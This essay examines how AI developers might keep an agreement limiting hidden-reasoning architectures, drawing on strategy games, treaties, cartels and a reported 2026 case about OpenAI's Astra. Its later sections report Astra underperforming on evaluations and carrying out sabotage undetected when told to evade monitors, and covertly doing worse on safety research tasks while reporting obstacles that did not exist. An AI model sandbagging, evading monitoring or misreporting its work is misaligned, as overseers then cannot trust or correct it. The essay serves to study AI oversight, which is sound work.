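Players rarely prioritized audits and relied heavily on hacking to learn about secret research. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system, whether or not the leader had broken a promise. Players also paid informants to steal secrets. In one example from the games, the Chinese government bribed employees of Western AI companies to reveal their research. Rewards for engineers who report a forbidden design might have to exceed what rivals would pay to copy it.

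Some of these outcomes follow from the way the game works. Its designers made companies pull ahead unless governments acted early. The facilitator also made cheating harder when teams had put more effort into verification, so the game isn't evidence that verification would work in reality. Asking each team in private whether it wants to cheat may itself encourage cheating. Players who deploy a dangerous system risk only an unlucky dice roll, and delaying may leave everyone without an ending to the game.

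The published findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game. They completed a standard record for only 17 of the 43 games and give few counts, so readers cannot convert words such as "usually" into rates. Still, many players already worried about AI risk, which makes it more striking that no team delayed.

Communication seems to have helped more in the laboratory, where participants soon discovered deception, than in the strategy game Intelligence Rising. In the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, partners could exchange only price proposals, but each saw the other's actual price at the end of the round, and pairs in a cartel charged more than pairs outside one. In Intelligence Rising, players could negotiate freely, but a team could sign a treaty and secretly continue the research it banned.

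In all three kinds of study, cooperation weakened when players could foresee the end of the game. Hastily drafted agreements in Intelligence Rising often collapsed in the closing minutes. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a similar collapse in laboratory games of known length, and in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* war became more likely when the models knew how many rounds remained. Real developers have no scheduled last round, but a developer that expected a forbidden design to decide the race might act as if it were in the last round.

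## Historical agreements to hold back a better design

States, companies and scientists have agreed to give up things that at least one of them wanted, such as a bigger battleship, a new weapon or a cheap chemical. None of these agreements covered an algorithm, but they show how parties behave when more is at stake than the few euros a player can lose by choosing badly in an experiment. The questions to ask about each agreement are how much a party could gain by defecting, whether the others could see it, who stayed outside, and whether anyone compensated the parties that gave up most.

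### The naval treaties of 1922 to 1936

After the First World War, the leading naval powers were planning battleships far larger than any afloat. Japan had designed four ships of about 47,500 tonnes with 18-inch guns, and Britain was planning guns of the same size. In February 1922 the two countries signed the Washington Naval Treaty with the United States, France and Italy, and cancelled these ships. The treaty limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also fixed the total battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75. The five powers agreed to start almost no battleships for ten years, and in the next treaty, signed in London in 1930, they extended the pause to the end of 1936 (NavWeaps transcript, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*).

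Japan accepted a smaller fleet partly because the United States and Britain promised in return not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made it harder for either of them to fight near Japan. Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, also saw that accepting limits on his own navy would lead to a smaller American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams during the talks, so the American negotiators knew how low a ratio Japan would accept. In the earlier example of a side payment, by contrast, the payer had to guess what the other firm needed, so an offer failed half the time.

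Nobody could secretly build an extra battleship, because building one took several years in a shipyard that foreign officers could watch. But outsiders could not easily judge a ship's weight, and the treaties gave them no right to inspect it, so they relied on the figure each government reported. Italy declared its Zara-class cruisers at the permitted 10,000 tons, although they weighed over 11,000. Britain found out in 1936, when the *Gorizia* had to dock at Gibraltar for repairs nearly five years after she entered service. Some Japanese cruisers were also overweight, partly because their designers had miscalculated. Germany accepted similar limits in agreements with Britain, then declared the *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons and built her at nearly 42,000.

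Making a ship a tenth or a fifth heavier allowed thicker armour or more speed, but it could not overturn the ratio between two fleets. The equivalent under an architecture limit would be a developer running a few more loops than it declared.

The parties also exploited the wording. The treaty, published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), let each country build two aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons each and convert them from ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The United States did so, then used another clause, on protection against air and submarine attack, to bring both carriers to about 36,000 tons. Until 1930 cruisers were limited in size but not in number, so the navies competed in cruisers instead. By 1936 the negotiators were defining ships in minute detail. That year's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, transcribed by NavWeaps, classifies vessels partly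 by their speed and even their number of aircraft launchers. The parties to an architecture limit might need equally detailed definitions, and would probably put more research into whatever designs the limit didn't cover.

Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American one, and in December 1934 it openly gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington treaty. Britain, the United States and France signed a new treaty in March 1936 that limited guns to 14 inches, but the limit would return to 16 inches if Japan did not accept it by April 1937. An escalator clause also let a party exceed the tonnage limits if a country outside the treaty did so first.

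Japan refused to say what it was building, and in 1938 the three powers used the clause to raise the limit on battleships to 45,000 tons. They had underestimated the *Yamato*, which Japan had begun in November 1937. It displaced over 60,000 tons and carried the 18-inch guns that the treaty of 1922 had kept navies from deploying. The Japanese navy hid the guns' size by officially calling them 16-inch guns.

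The escalator clause was still useful because it let the remaining parties respond to an outsider in proportion, without abandoning all their limits on one another. They also had time to respond, because the *Yamato* took four years to build. An AI developer could adopt a forbidden design much faster, and its rivals might not know whether to respond with a few loops or with full latent reasoning.

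### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries began signing it in 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States did not have to give up much to sign the Biological Weapons Convention. President Nixon had already renounced the country's biological weapons in 1969, and his officials thought such weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. But biologists were then learning to move genes between organisms. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, helped persuade his government that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons, such as bacteria that antibiotics would not kill. The Soviet Union signed the convention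 and, at about the same time, set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that carried out secret weapons research. The whole Soviet programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

This is the closest historical parallel to automated research finding a forbidden design that is better than the permitted ones. The parties renounced a technology when it looked unpromising, and new science later made it attractive to one of them.

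The other parties were slow to find out. In April 1979, about four years after the convention took effect, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. The first strong evidence from inside the programme came in October 1989, fourteen and a half years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. In the earlier example of hidden cheating, even very patient firms could tolerate a detection lag of only about two years.

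Faster detection might not have deterred the Soviet Union, because the other parties did not want to return to biological weapons, just as the careful firm in the earlier example would not adopt a design it thought too dangerous. A party that cheated would not have lost much else either. The convention provides for cooperation in peaceful biology, but it has no fund for paying countries that comply and withholding money from those that don't.

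Later attempts to add inspections failed. Russia admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States, but the visits stopped within a few years because the three governments could not agree on access to military sites. Negotiators then spent more than six years working on inspections for all parties. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and of American defensive research. Coe and Vaynman describe the same conflict between inspection and secrecy, which is hard to avoid when the same laboratory equipment can be used for a vaccine and a weapon.

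Countries outside the agreement mattered less here than they did for the navies. Israel never signed, but the worst known violator was a founding member, and South Africa also ran a secret programme after joining.

### The American car makers' agreement on pollution controls

The car makers' agreement is the only one of these cases in which competing firms limited their own research and engineering. By the early 1950s, scientists had shown that car exhaust was causing much of the smog in Los Angeles, and local officials were pressing the manufacturers to act. In 1955 the manufacturers responded with a joint programme, agreeing to share their patents and research on pollution controls without charging one another. *Before the Muskie Act*, Ate Up With Motor's history of early emissions rules, lists 14 signatories, including General Motors, Ford and Chrysler.

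In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*, District Judge Real (1973) found that the automakers had also agreed not to announce a new pollution-control device, or release information about one, unless the others agreed. In 1957 Ford engineers publicly described promising work on catalytic converters, which remove pollutants from exhaust. Chrysler and General Motors felt that Ford had done this for publicity. According to Ate Up With Motor, the industry's engineering committee responded in January 1958 by calling for a single announcement and a uniform adoption date for any device.

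The State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), which 14 other states joined, alleges that car manufacturers agreed to wait until 1963 to fit a simple device nationwide, although they could have fitted it on 1962 models and some were willing to. The device fed gases that leaked from the engine's crankcase back into the cylinders, where they burned. The complaint also alleges that the companies agreed to delay an improved version. No court ever tested these allegations at trial.

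#### Why the agreement was easy to keep

A manufacturer could gain little by breaking the agreement. Cleaner air benefits everyone in a city, so few buyers would pay extra for a car that polluted less. Releasing a device early would mainly have brought good publicity, and it might have encouraged regulators to make one compulsory. Competitors would have noticed as soon as the device went on sale.

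The shared patents further reduced the temptation to defect, because a firm that must give its rivals any useful device it develops cannot get a lasting lead from it. In the earlier two-firm example, the temptation disappeared when a rival could copy the design at once. The companies seem to have applied the same principle to outside inventions. The states alleged that an inventor who licensed a patent to one signatory had to offer the others equally good terms.

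An agreement to share designs could therefore help to stabilise an architecture limit. However, firms that know they must share a discovery have less reason to look for one. That is welcome if the discovery would be dangerous, but it also discourages the search for safer designs. The car makers' case shows this drawback clearly. Judge Real described the results of their joint programme as less than spectacular, and suggested in a footnote that industry solves such problems with enthusiasm only when the government puts some profit into it.

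Pressure from firms that had not signed the agreement weakened it. A 1960 California law required exhaust controls on new cars once the state had approved at least two suitable devices. In 1964 the state approved four, all from independent companies. The car makers had said they could not have exhaust controls ready before their 1967 models, but they then fitted their own systems to 1966 models sold in California. Time magazine reported the government's claim that they did so only because outside companies had developed similar devices. The independent companies gained little, since the car makers rejected the systems of at least two of them.

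#### The settlement of 1969

The Justice Department sued four automakers and their trade association in January 1969 for conspiring to eliminate competition in pollution controls. A grand jury had already spent 18 months on the case without issuing an indictment, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The companies denied wrongdoing and refused to admit liability in any settlement, and after eight months of negotiation the two sides settled without an admission.

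According to ELR's legal digest *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the settlement barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators. A revised version, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), permitted lawful joint research but still prohibited any agreement to delay installing a device. It also required the companies to license their pooled patents royalty-free to anyone who asked.

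States and cities then sued over the polluted air and lost. Judge Real assumed for the sake of argument that the companies had agreed to some delay, but ruled that antitrust law protects competition and offers no remedy for smog. The plaintiffs had conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue. An appeals court dismissed suits by 22 states and many others in 1976, according to ELR's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). The documents are good evidence that rivals coordinated the release of a technology for years, but nobody has established how long this delayed any device.

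The car makers' incentives also differed from those of AI developers. Pollution controls benefited the public but cost the manufacturers money, so the manufacturers wanted to hold them back. A more capable AI design would be profitable for the developer that used it, while the public would bear much of the risk. The ease with which the car makers kept their agreement is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers would keep theirs. Antitrust law could, however, be an obstacle to both kinds of agreement.

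### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers once used gases called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their use of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out completely.

Poorer countries had contributed little to the problem and wanted cheap refrigerators. China and India did not join at first. In 1990 the richer countries created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. Its first budget was $160 million over three years, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. Both had joined by mid-1992. Developing countries also got about ten more years to comply.

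Donors have since paid more than $4 billion into the fund, and they set a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Rich and poor countries have equal votes in the body that approves each project, and the fund has often paid in instalments as a country meets its targets. In 1999, for example, it agreed to pay China $150 million over several years to shut down its CFC production by 2010. This design deals with two of the weaknesses of side payments in the earlier models. Donors contribute according to a fixed scale, so they can't each wait for the others to pay, and a country that takes the money without complying can lose the next instalment.

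The protocol also penalised countries that did not join. From 1990, parties could no longer import CFCs from them, and parties later stopped exporting CFCs to them and restricted trade in products that contained the gases. As more countries joined, those outside lost both customers and suppliers. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

Research helped too. Once companies knew they would have to give up CFCs, they found substitutes faster and more cheaply than many had expected, which reduced the temptation to defect. In the Soviet Union, research on biological weapons increased that temptation. Automated AI research could do either, depending on whether it improved the permitted designs faster than the forbidden ones.

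#### Illegal CFC-11 in eastern China

The protocol's most serious known violation concerned CFC-11, a gas used to make foam. Countries had reported ending production by 2010, and the amount in the air should have fallen steadily. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, reported that it had been falling only half as fast since 2012. Annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The team concluded that someone was probably making the gas again, most likely in eastern Asia.

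Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators that they used CFC-11. It was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made good foam. In May 2019 researchers led by Matthew Rigby used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They estimated that the region released about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year more in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, or at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. They could not locate the rest because large parts of the world are too far from a monitoring station.

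The Chinese government increased its inspections and destroyed some illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to near their pre-2012 level.

The violation went undiscovered for about six years, much longer than an agreement can survive in the models. But in those models the cheat is a party to the agreement, and the other parties respond by cheating too. Here the cheats were small companies whose own government had promised to stop them, and no other country wanted to go back to CFCs. The most similar case for AI would be a start-up or university group secretly using a forbidden design in a state that was trying to enforce the limit. The outcome is much weaker evidence of what would happen if the state itself were cheating.

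### A scientific norm on editing human embryos

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared it irresponsible to produce such a person until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. Most of the field accepted this, and official guidelines in China already prohibited the practice. Laboratory research on embryos could continue in many countries. An equivalent limit on AI architectures would restrict the use of a design but still allow research on it.

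In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, China, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third such child was born in 2019. Other scientists' published research had by then made the technique cheap, and He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and willing parents. He stood to be the first person to do it, and seems to have expected admiration.

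Several people knew about He's work before it became public. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello told He that he disapproved but did not make it public. The public found out seven months later, when a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the trial in a Chinese registry. By then the twins had been born. In the experiments on cartels, members often reported one another when they could expect an amnesty or a reward. Those who knew about He's work could expect neither, and they had no obvious authority to tell.

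A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. No other birth from an edited embryo has come to light. The norm may therefore have influenced nearly everyone who had the skills, although the risk to a scientist's career and the small medical benefit would have discouraged most of them anyway. Some are now moving closer to attempting such a birth. In 2025 the American start-up Preventive announced it had raised about $30 million for research on editing embryos, and said it would not attempt a pregnancy until it had shown the method to be safe.

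Near-universal agreement isn't enough if a norm has to prevent every violation. An architecture limit would have the same problem if the first defection did all the harm, as in one of the earlier models.

### How long cartels last

Cartels provide many more cases than treaties do. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a survey of earlier research, found that cartels last about five years on average. Many collapse within a year, but many others last five to ten years, and some last for decades.

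*Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven. That average corresponds to roughly a 1 per cent chance of ending in any month. Secret agreements between competitors can thus last much longer than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, even with no court to enforce them.

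Cheating was common but seldom ended a cartel. Authorities ended almost 80 per cent of the cartels, sometimes after a member had confessed in return for an amnesty. About a sixth ended earlier, and Levenstein and Suslow attribute only six of the 81 endings mainly to cheating. Others failed because of competition from outsiders. The vitamin B6 cartel lost control when Chinese producers outside the cartel raised their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993. In the earlier survey, the two most frequent causes of failure were new competitors and trouble renegotiating the deal when conditions changed. If AI progressed rapidly, the parties to an architecture limit would have a great deal to renegotiate.

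Cartel members usually knew what the others were doing. Eighty per cent of the cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices, and some used outside accountants. Members of one European cardboard packaging cartel sent their figures to a Swiss company, which returned only the combined totals. This is a working precedent for a monitor that keeps each party's secrets, although the company relied on members to report truthfully.

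#### Compensation and punishment

A third of the cartels had agreed in advance how to compensate members whose sales fell short. In the vitamin A cartel, a producer that had sold well over its quota by the end of the year had to buy vitamins from the others. Cartels with such a scheme were significantly less likely to break up of their own accord. Only 19 per cent of the cartels punished a member, and they were significantly more likely to break up in this way.

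This doesn't necessarily contradict Green and Porter, in whose model occasional punishment keeps a cartel alive, because a cartel may depend on threats it never has to carry out. Levenstein and Suslow think the threat of retaliation was present almost everywhere. Punishment may also have been a symptom of trouble, since it often followed disputes over the terms, which price wars rarely settled. Compensation schemes may have worked well because they arose among firms that already trusted one another. The figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

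An architecture agreement could similarly require a developer that exceeded the agreed depth by mistake to give the others access to the model, or a share of its revenue, before anyone considered ending the limit. This would suit small and accidental violations, but it would do little to stop a developer that expected to win the overall competition with the forbidden design.

A cartel was also more likely to break up if one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, presumably because a firm close to bankruptcy cares little about profits several years away. General interest rates had no clear effect in this sample, but *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, a later study by Levenstein and Suslow of more than 500 American cartels, found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The findings on weak firms and high interest rates both fit the theory that impatience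 undermines cooperation. They suggest that the least financially secure AI developer, which may not be the most advanced one, could be the first to break a limit.

### What the cases suggest, and how far to trust them

| Agreement | What a defector could gain | Time before the others found out | Outsiders | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties | A somewhat stronger ship | Nearly five years for the *Gorizia* | Japan, from 1937 | No new forts in the western Pacific |
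| Biological Weapons Convention | A new kind of weapon | Over 14 years for firm evidence | Few of importance | Almost none |
| Car makers' agreement | Good publicity | None, as a device on sale is visible | Makers of control devices | Free use of shared patents |
| Montreal Protocol | Cheaper foam | About six years for CFC-11 | None by 2009 | Over $4 billion |
| Norm on embryo editing | Fame | At least seven months | Nobody formally bound | None |

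The agreements held best when a defector could gain little. From the start, the car makers had little to gain by defecting, and the same became true for CFCs as substitutes improved. The Montreal Protocol survived even though violations were slow to be detected. Faster detection would probably not have saved the naval treaties, because Japan left openly once it wanted a larger fleet. The speed of detection seems to matter most when a party is tempted to cheat but would still rather keep the agreement than lose it.

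Most of the more durable agreements came with compensation. The two with almost none had the most flagrant secret violations. Five cases are too few to show that compensation caused the difference, though, and it would have been hard to pay Soviet leaders to give up weapons that nobody could see.

The most relevant comparison for an architecture limit is between the agreements on CFCs and biological weapons, because in both cases the technology changed after the parties had signed. Better substitutes made the CFC agreement easier to keep, while better weapons made the biological weapons agreement harder to keep. None of these cases is an example of a voluntary limit surviving a large and growing temptation, which an architecture limit would face if automated research mainly improved the forbidden design.

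This evidence has several biases. People remember the agreements that achieved something or failed spectacularly, and forget the proposals that nobody signed. Successful secret cheating also leaves no record, so a historian in 1978 would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. The cartel data include only cartels that prosecutors found. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed, that was no longer raising prices much, but not about a far more profitable one in another chemical. The data may therefore omit the most successful cartels, which would make the average length too low, and many that collapsed too quickly for anyone to notice, which would make it too high.

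A ship or a gas is also much easier to observe than an algorithm. Britain could weigh the *Gorizia* in a dock, and any country can measure CFC-11, which stays in the air for about 50 years. An AI architecture may leave no physical trace outside its developer's computers. In this respect it is most like the Soviet laboratories, which stayed hidden until someone who had worked there revealed them.

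## OpenAI's Astra and the informal norm on readable reasoning

AI developers have never signed a limit on architecture, but in July 2025 some of their researchers put in writing an informal norm that developers should try to keep their models' reasoning readable. In September 2026, a news report that OpenAI's newest model used recurrent depth put that norm under strain. This episode is the closest thing so far to a real test of how developers would treat an architecture limit.

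### What researchers asked of developers

The norm rests mainly on the paper by Korbak and colleagues, who worked for competing companies. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, test for it and publish the results. On architecture, they asked only that developers weigh and document any decision to use a design without a monitorable chain of thought. They set no maximum depth and proposed no penalty, and as researchers they could not commit their employers to anything. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommended related norms in a January 2026 brief, which was also nonbinding.

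The request to publish results had a little more force in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that the European Union's code of practice turns such a report into a filing to the AI Office, the EU's AI regulator. The developer must therefore inform the regulator but can still choose the design.

OpenAI helped make the norm more concrete. It published a set of monitorability tests in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the test data. Between the two, OpenAI found that models struggled to deliberately reshape their written reasoning to get past a monitor. By the spring of 2026, developers had a public way to measure monitorability, but no agreed score below which they should hold a model back.

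### The report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used recurrent depth, which lets a model do more work between one written token and the next. Hashim says the site relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". A TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) described Astra's use of the technique as limited.

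Safety researchers reacted with alarm. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with expletives. He had a particular reason to take notice, because the scenario *AI 2027* had described this kind of recurrence as a prelude to AI systems escaping human monitoring. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines, as quoted in *What Is a Looped Transformer?*

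Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, replied within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes him as saying that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought.

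Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. When Hashim's publication, Transformer, asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it back to Pachocki's post. The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth rests on The Information's anonymous source, and the claim about how deep its computation runs rests on Pachocki's word. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, thought The Information might have misunderstood the technique or meant a different one. He argued that reusing layers does not by itself suppress the chain of thought, though a model that makes more passes may need to write less.

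#### What OpenAI confirmed about monitorability

OpenAI did confirm that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the safety overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September. The company reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

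OpenAI gives two reasons for not being more worried. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, so evasion may mostly be a risk on tasks that need little reasoning. It also considers Astra better aligned, meaning more likely to do what its developer and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, if the monitors relied partly on the written reasoning, a model that left more incriminating material out of that reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

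The overview does not mention recurrence or attribute the decline to any change in architecture. Astra may have become harder to monitor because of a loop, other improvements in its training, or both.

### A small increase in depth or the first of many

The reassuring interpretation is that OpenAI used looping to do what developers have done for years by adding layers. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with layer counts. GPT-2 had 48 layers and GPT-3 had 96. If GPT-4 had 120 and Astra passes information through the equivalent of 180 (both figures are invented), the increase continues the trend. Raschka similarly compares looping to moving from a smaller model to a larger one in the same family.

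A factor of two is also smaller than some differences between existing models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth for Google's Gemma 3 models, and these differ by a factor of 2.6 between the smallest and largest models. GPT-4 could do so little in one step that its successors had to write out intermediate reasoning to solve hard problems. A model with at most twice GPT-4's depth should still need to write down much of its reasoning.

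The last argument has a weakness, because OpenAI's November study found that models that predict text better can also do more without writing out their reasoning. Figures the company released later that month suggest that its models' text prediction had improved a great deal since GPT-5.2, so Astra can probably do considerably more than GPT-4 could in the same number of steps.

Critics were less worried about Astra than about its successors. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said he did not know whether Astra was much harder to monitor than earlier models, but he was concerned that OpenAI could now increase the recurrence massively. Greenblatt feared a natural progression towards a model that reasons almost entirely in its internal numbers, and hoped OpenAI would go no further.

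Loops make such a progression easier than real layers do, because they add depth without adding parameters. If each new model could be twice as deep as the last, four releases could multiply the depth by 16 without any single step looking dramatic. Pachocki's comparison avoids this problem by using GPT-4 as a fixed baseline, but he did not promise to stay within a factor of two.

According to Hashim, some critics thought that no company should weaken monitorability at all for the sake of performance, because doing so would break a useful symbolic barrier. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI was risking a taboo that it and Anthropic had worked to establish, and that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom. A complete ban has the advantage that nobody has to agree on how much weakening is too much. But it would be hard to apply consistently, since ordinary improvements in text prediction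 also reduce a model's need to write out its reasoning.

### Why the norm could not settle the argument

Both sides could claim to be defending the norm because nobody had defined it. Whether OpenAI kept the norm depends on what one thinks it requires.

| What a developer should do | Did OpenAI do it with Astra? |
|---|---|
| Never trade monitorability for performance | No, if the report is right and OpenAI used loops to improve performance or cut costs |
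| Keep depth close to that of earlier models | Yes, by Pachocki's figure |
| Keep monitorability from falling | No, by OpenAI's own account |
| Test monitorability and publish the result | Yes |
| Explain which design choices affected it | Not in the safety overview |

The request that Korbak and colleagues made about new architectures is of little help here, because it concerned designs that lack a monitorable chain of thought. Astra still has one, even if monitors now catch less by reading it. A company's models can gradually become less monitorable without the request ever clearly applying.

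Outsiders cannot check Pachocki's figure either, because OpenAI has never published the number of layers in GPT-4 and Pachocki did not explain how he measured depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already proposed a measure and suggested more than one way to decide which parts of a computation count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues built their own definition on one of those suggestions. Pachocki may have used either measure or something simpler.

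How depth is measured could matter a great deal. A looped model can save memory by keeping, for each earlier token, only the numbers from its last trip through the loop. A later token could then read those numbers on its first trip, so information would return from the end of the loop to the beginning without becoming text. The four-layer model in the earlier example, which ran two of its layers three times, had a depth of eight. With this shortcut, its hidden path would grow by four steps with every token and reach about 4,000 steps after 1,000 tokens, as long as the path in full latent reasoning. Two engineers could therefore describe the same model as having a depth of eight or of 4,000. Pachocki's statement excludes such a design only if he counted these paths. There is no good evidence that Astra works this way.

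### What followed, up to December 2026

On 10 November OpenAI published its study of why monitorability changes. Its authors include Pachocki and Tomek Korbak, who was first author of the 2025 paper and has since left the company. They examined reasoning without a chain of thought, and how well a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, could increase that control, as could training on text written by other models. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

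According to a summary by Inc. Russia, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some of the tests. Greater control may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds.

A week later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. So the trend OpenAI said in September it was taking seriously continued through another release. This does not show that OpenAI added more loops, since any of the other causes in its November study could have had the same effect.

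Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), citing the GPT-6.2 system card, reports that the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51 per cent when it also saw all the written reasoning. A plausible explanation can evidently mislead a monitor. The institute suggested that models from the same family may share blind spots, but OpenAI did not report the number of records or why the monitor did worse with the reasoning.

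In other tests, researchers have found the opposite: reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not. The result is therefore not a reason to stop reading it. But it does mean that a readable chain of thought is less useful than developers may have assumed when they endorsed the norm, so they have less reason to make sacrifices to follow it.

#### An example of what monitors can miss

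In November OpenAI also described a problem that its researchers had first noticed in everyday use. When Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, the researchers gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making AI more capable. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16 per cent on the capability versions, according to results quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved like this.

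In most of the original sessions, Astra's chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do worse, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour. Marcus Williams, who commented on the findings, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought it more likely that the model considered the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse them openly. Nobody has linked the behaviour to recurrent depth. It still shows the risk to a developer of giving up some monitorability, because Astra did worse on the tasks meant to keep later models safe.

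#### What rivals did

There is little evidence about other developers. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish account of the TechCrunch article, repeats The Information's claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also discussed the technique. It is unclear whether either later used it. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, with a safety report that thezvi calls robust in *AI #190*, and Meta has released Muse Wonder. None of Google, Meta, Anthropic or xAI is known to have renounced recurrent depth.

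The lack of disclosure from these companies is weak evidence about what they are doing, since OpenAI's own reported use became public through a leak. Chinese developers have been more open about their designs. Raschka compares Astra with Nanbeige 4.2, a Chinese model that repeats transformer layers, and Redwood's analysis had already singled out Kimi-K3 for its depth per layer. Both designs are known because their developers publish such details, so these examples do not show that Chinese developers use such designs more than American ones do.

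In late November, Pachocki proposed a different shared measure, perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use the comparison to set common safety standards. OpenAI published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped the field could agree on common limits. thezvi objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity ignores everything a model learns after its initial training and that different ways of splitting text into tokens give different scores. A limit on perplexity would slow one cause of declining monitorability but would not limit how many loops a developer could run.

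### What OpenAI had to gain and lose

OpenAI has not explained why it used recurrent depth, if it did. The method has clear commercial appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that it can reduce the computing power a model needs for each prompt, at a time when many businesses are complaining about the cost of the most advanced models.

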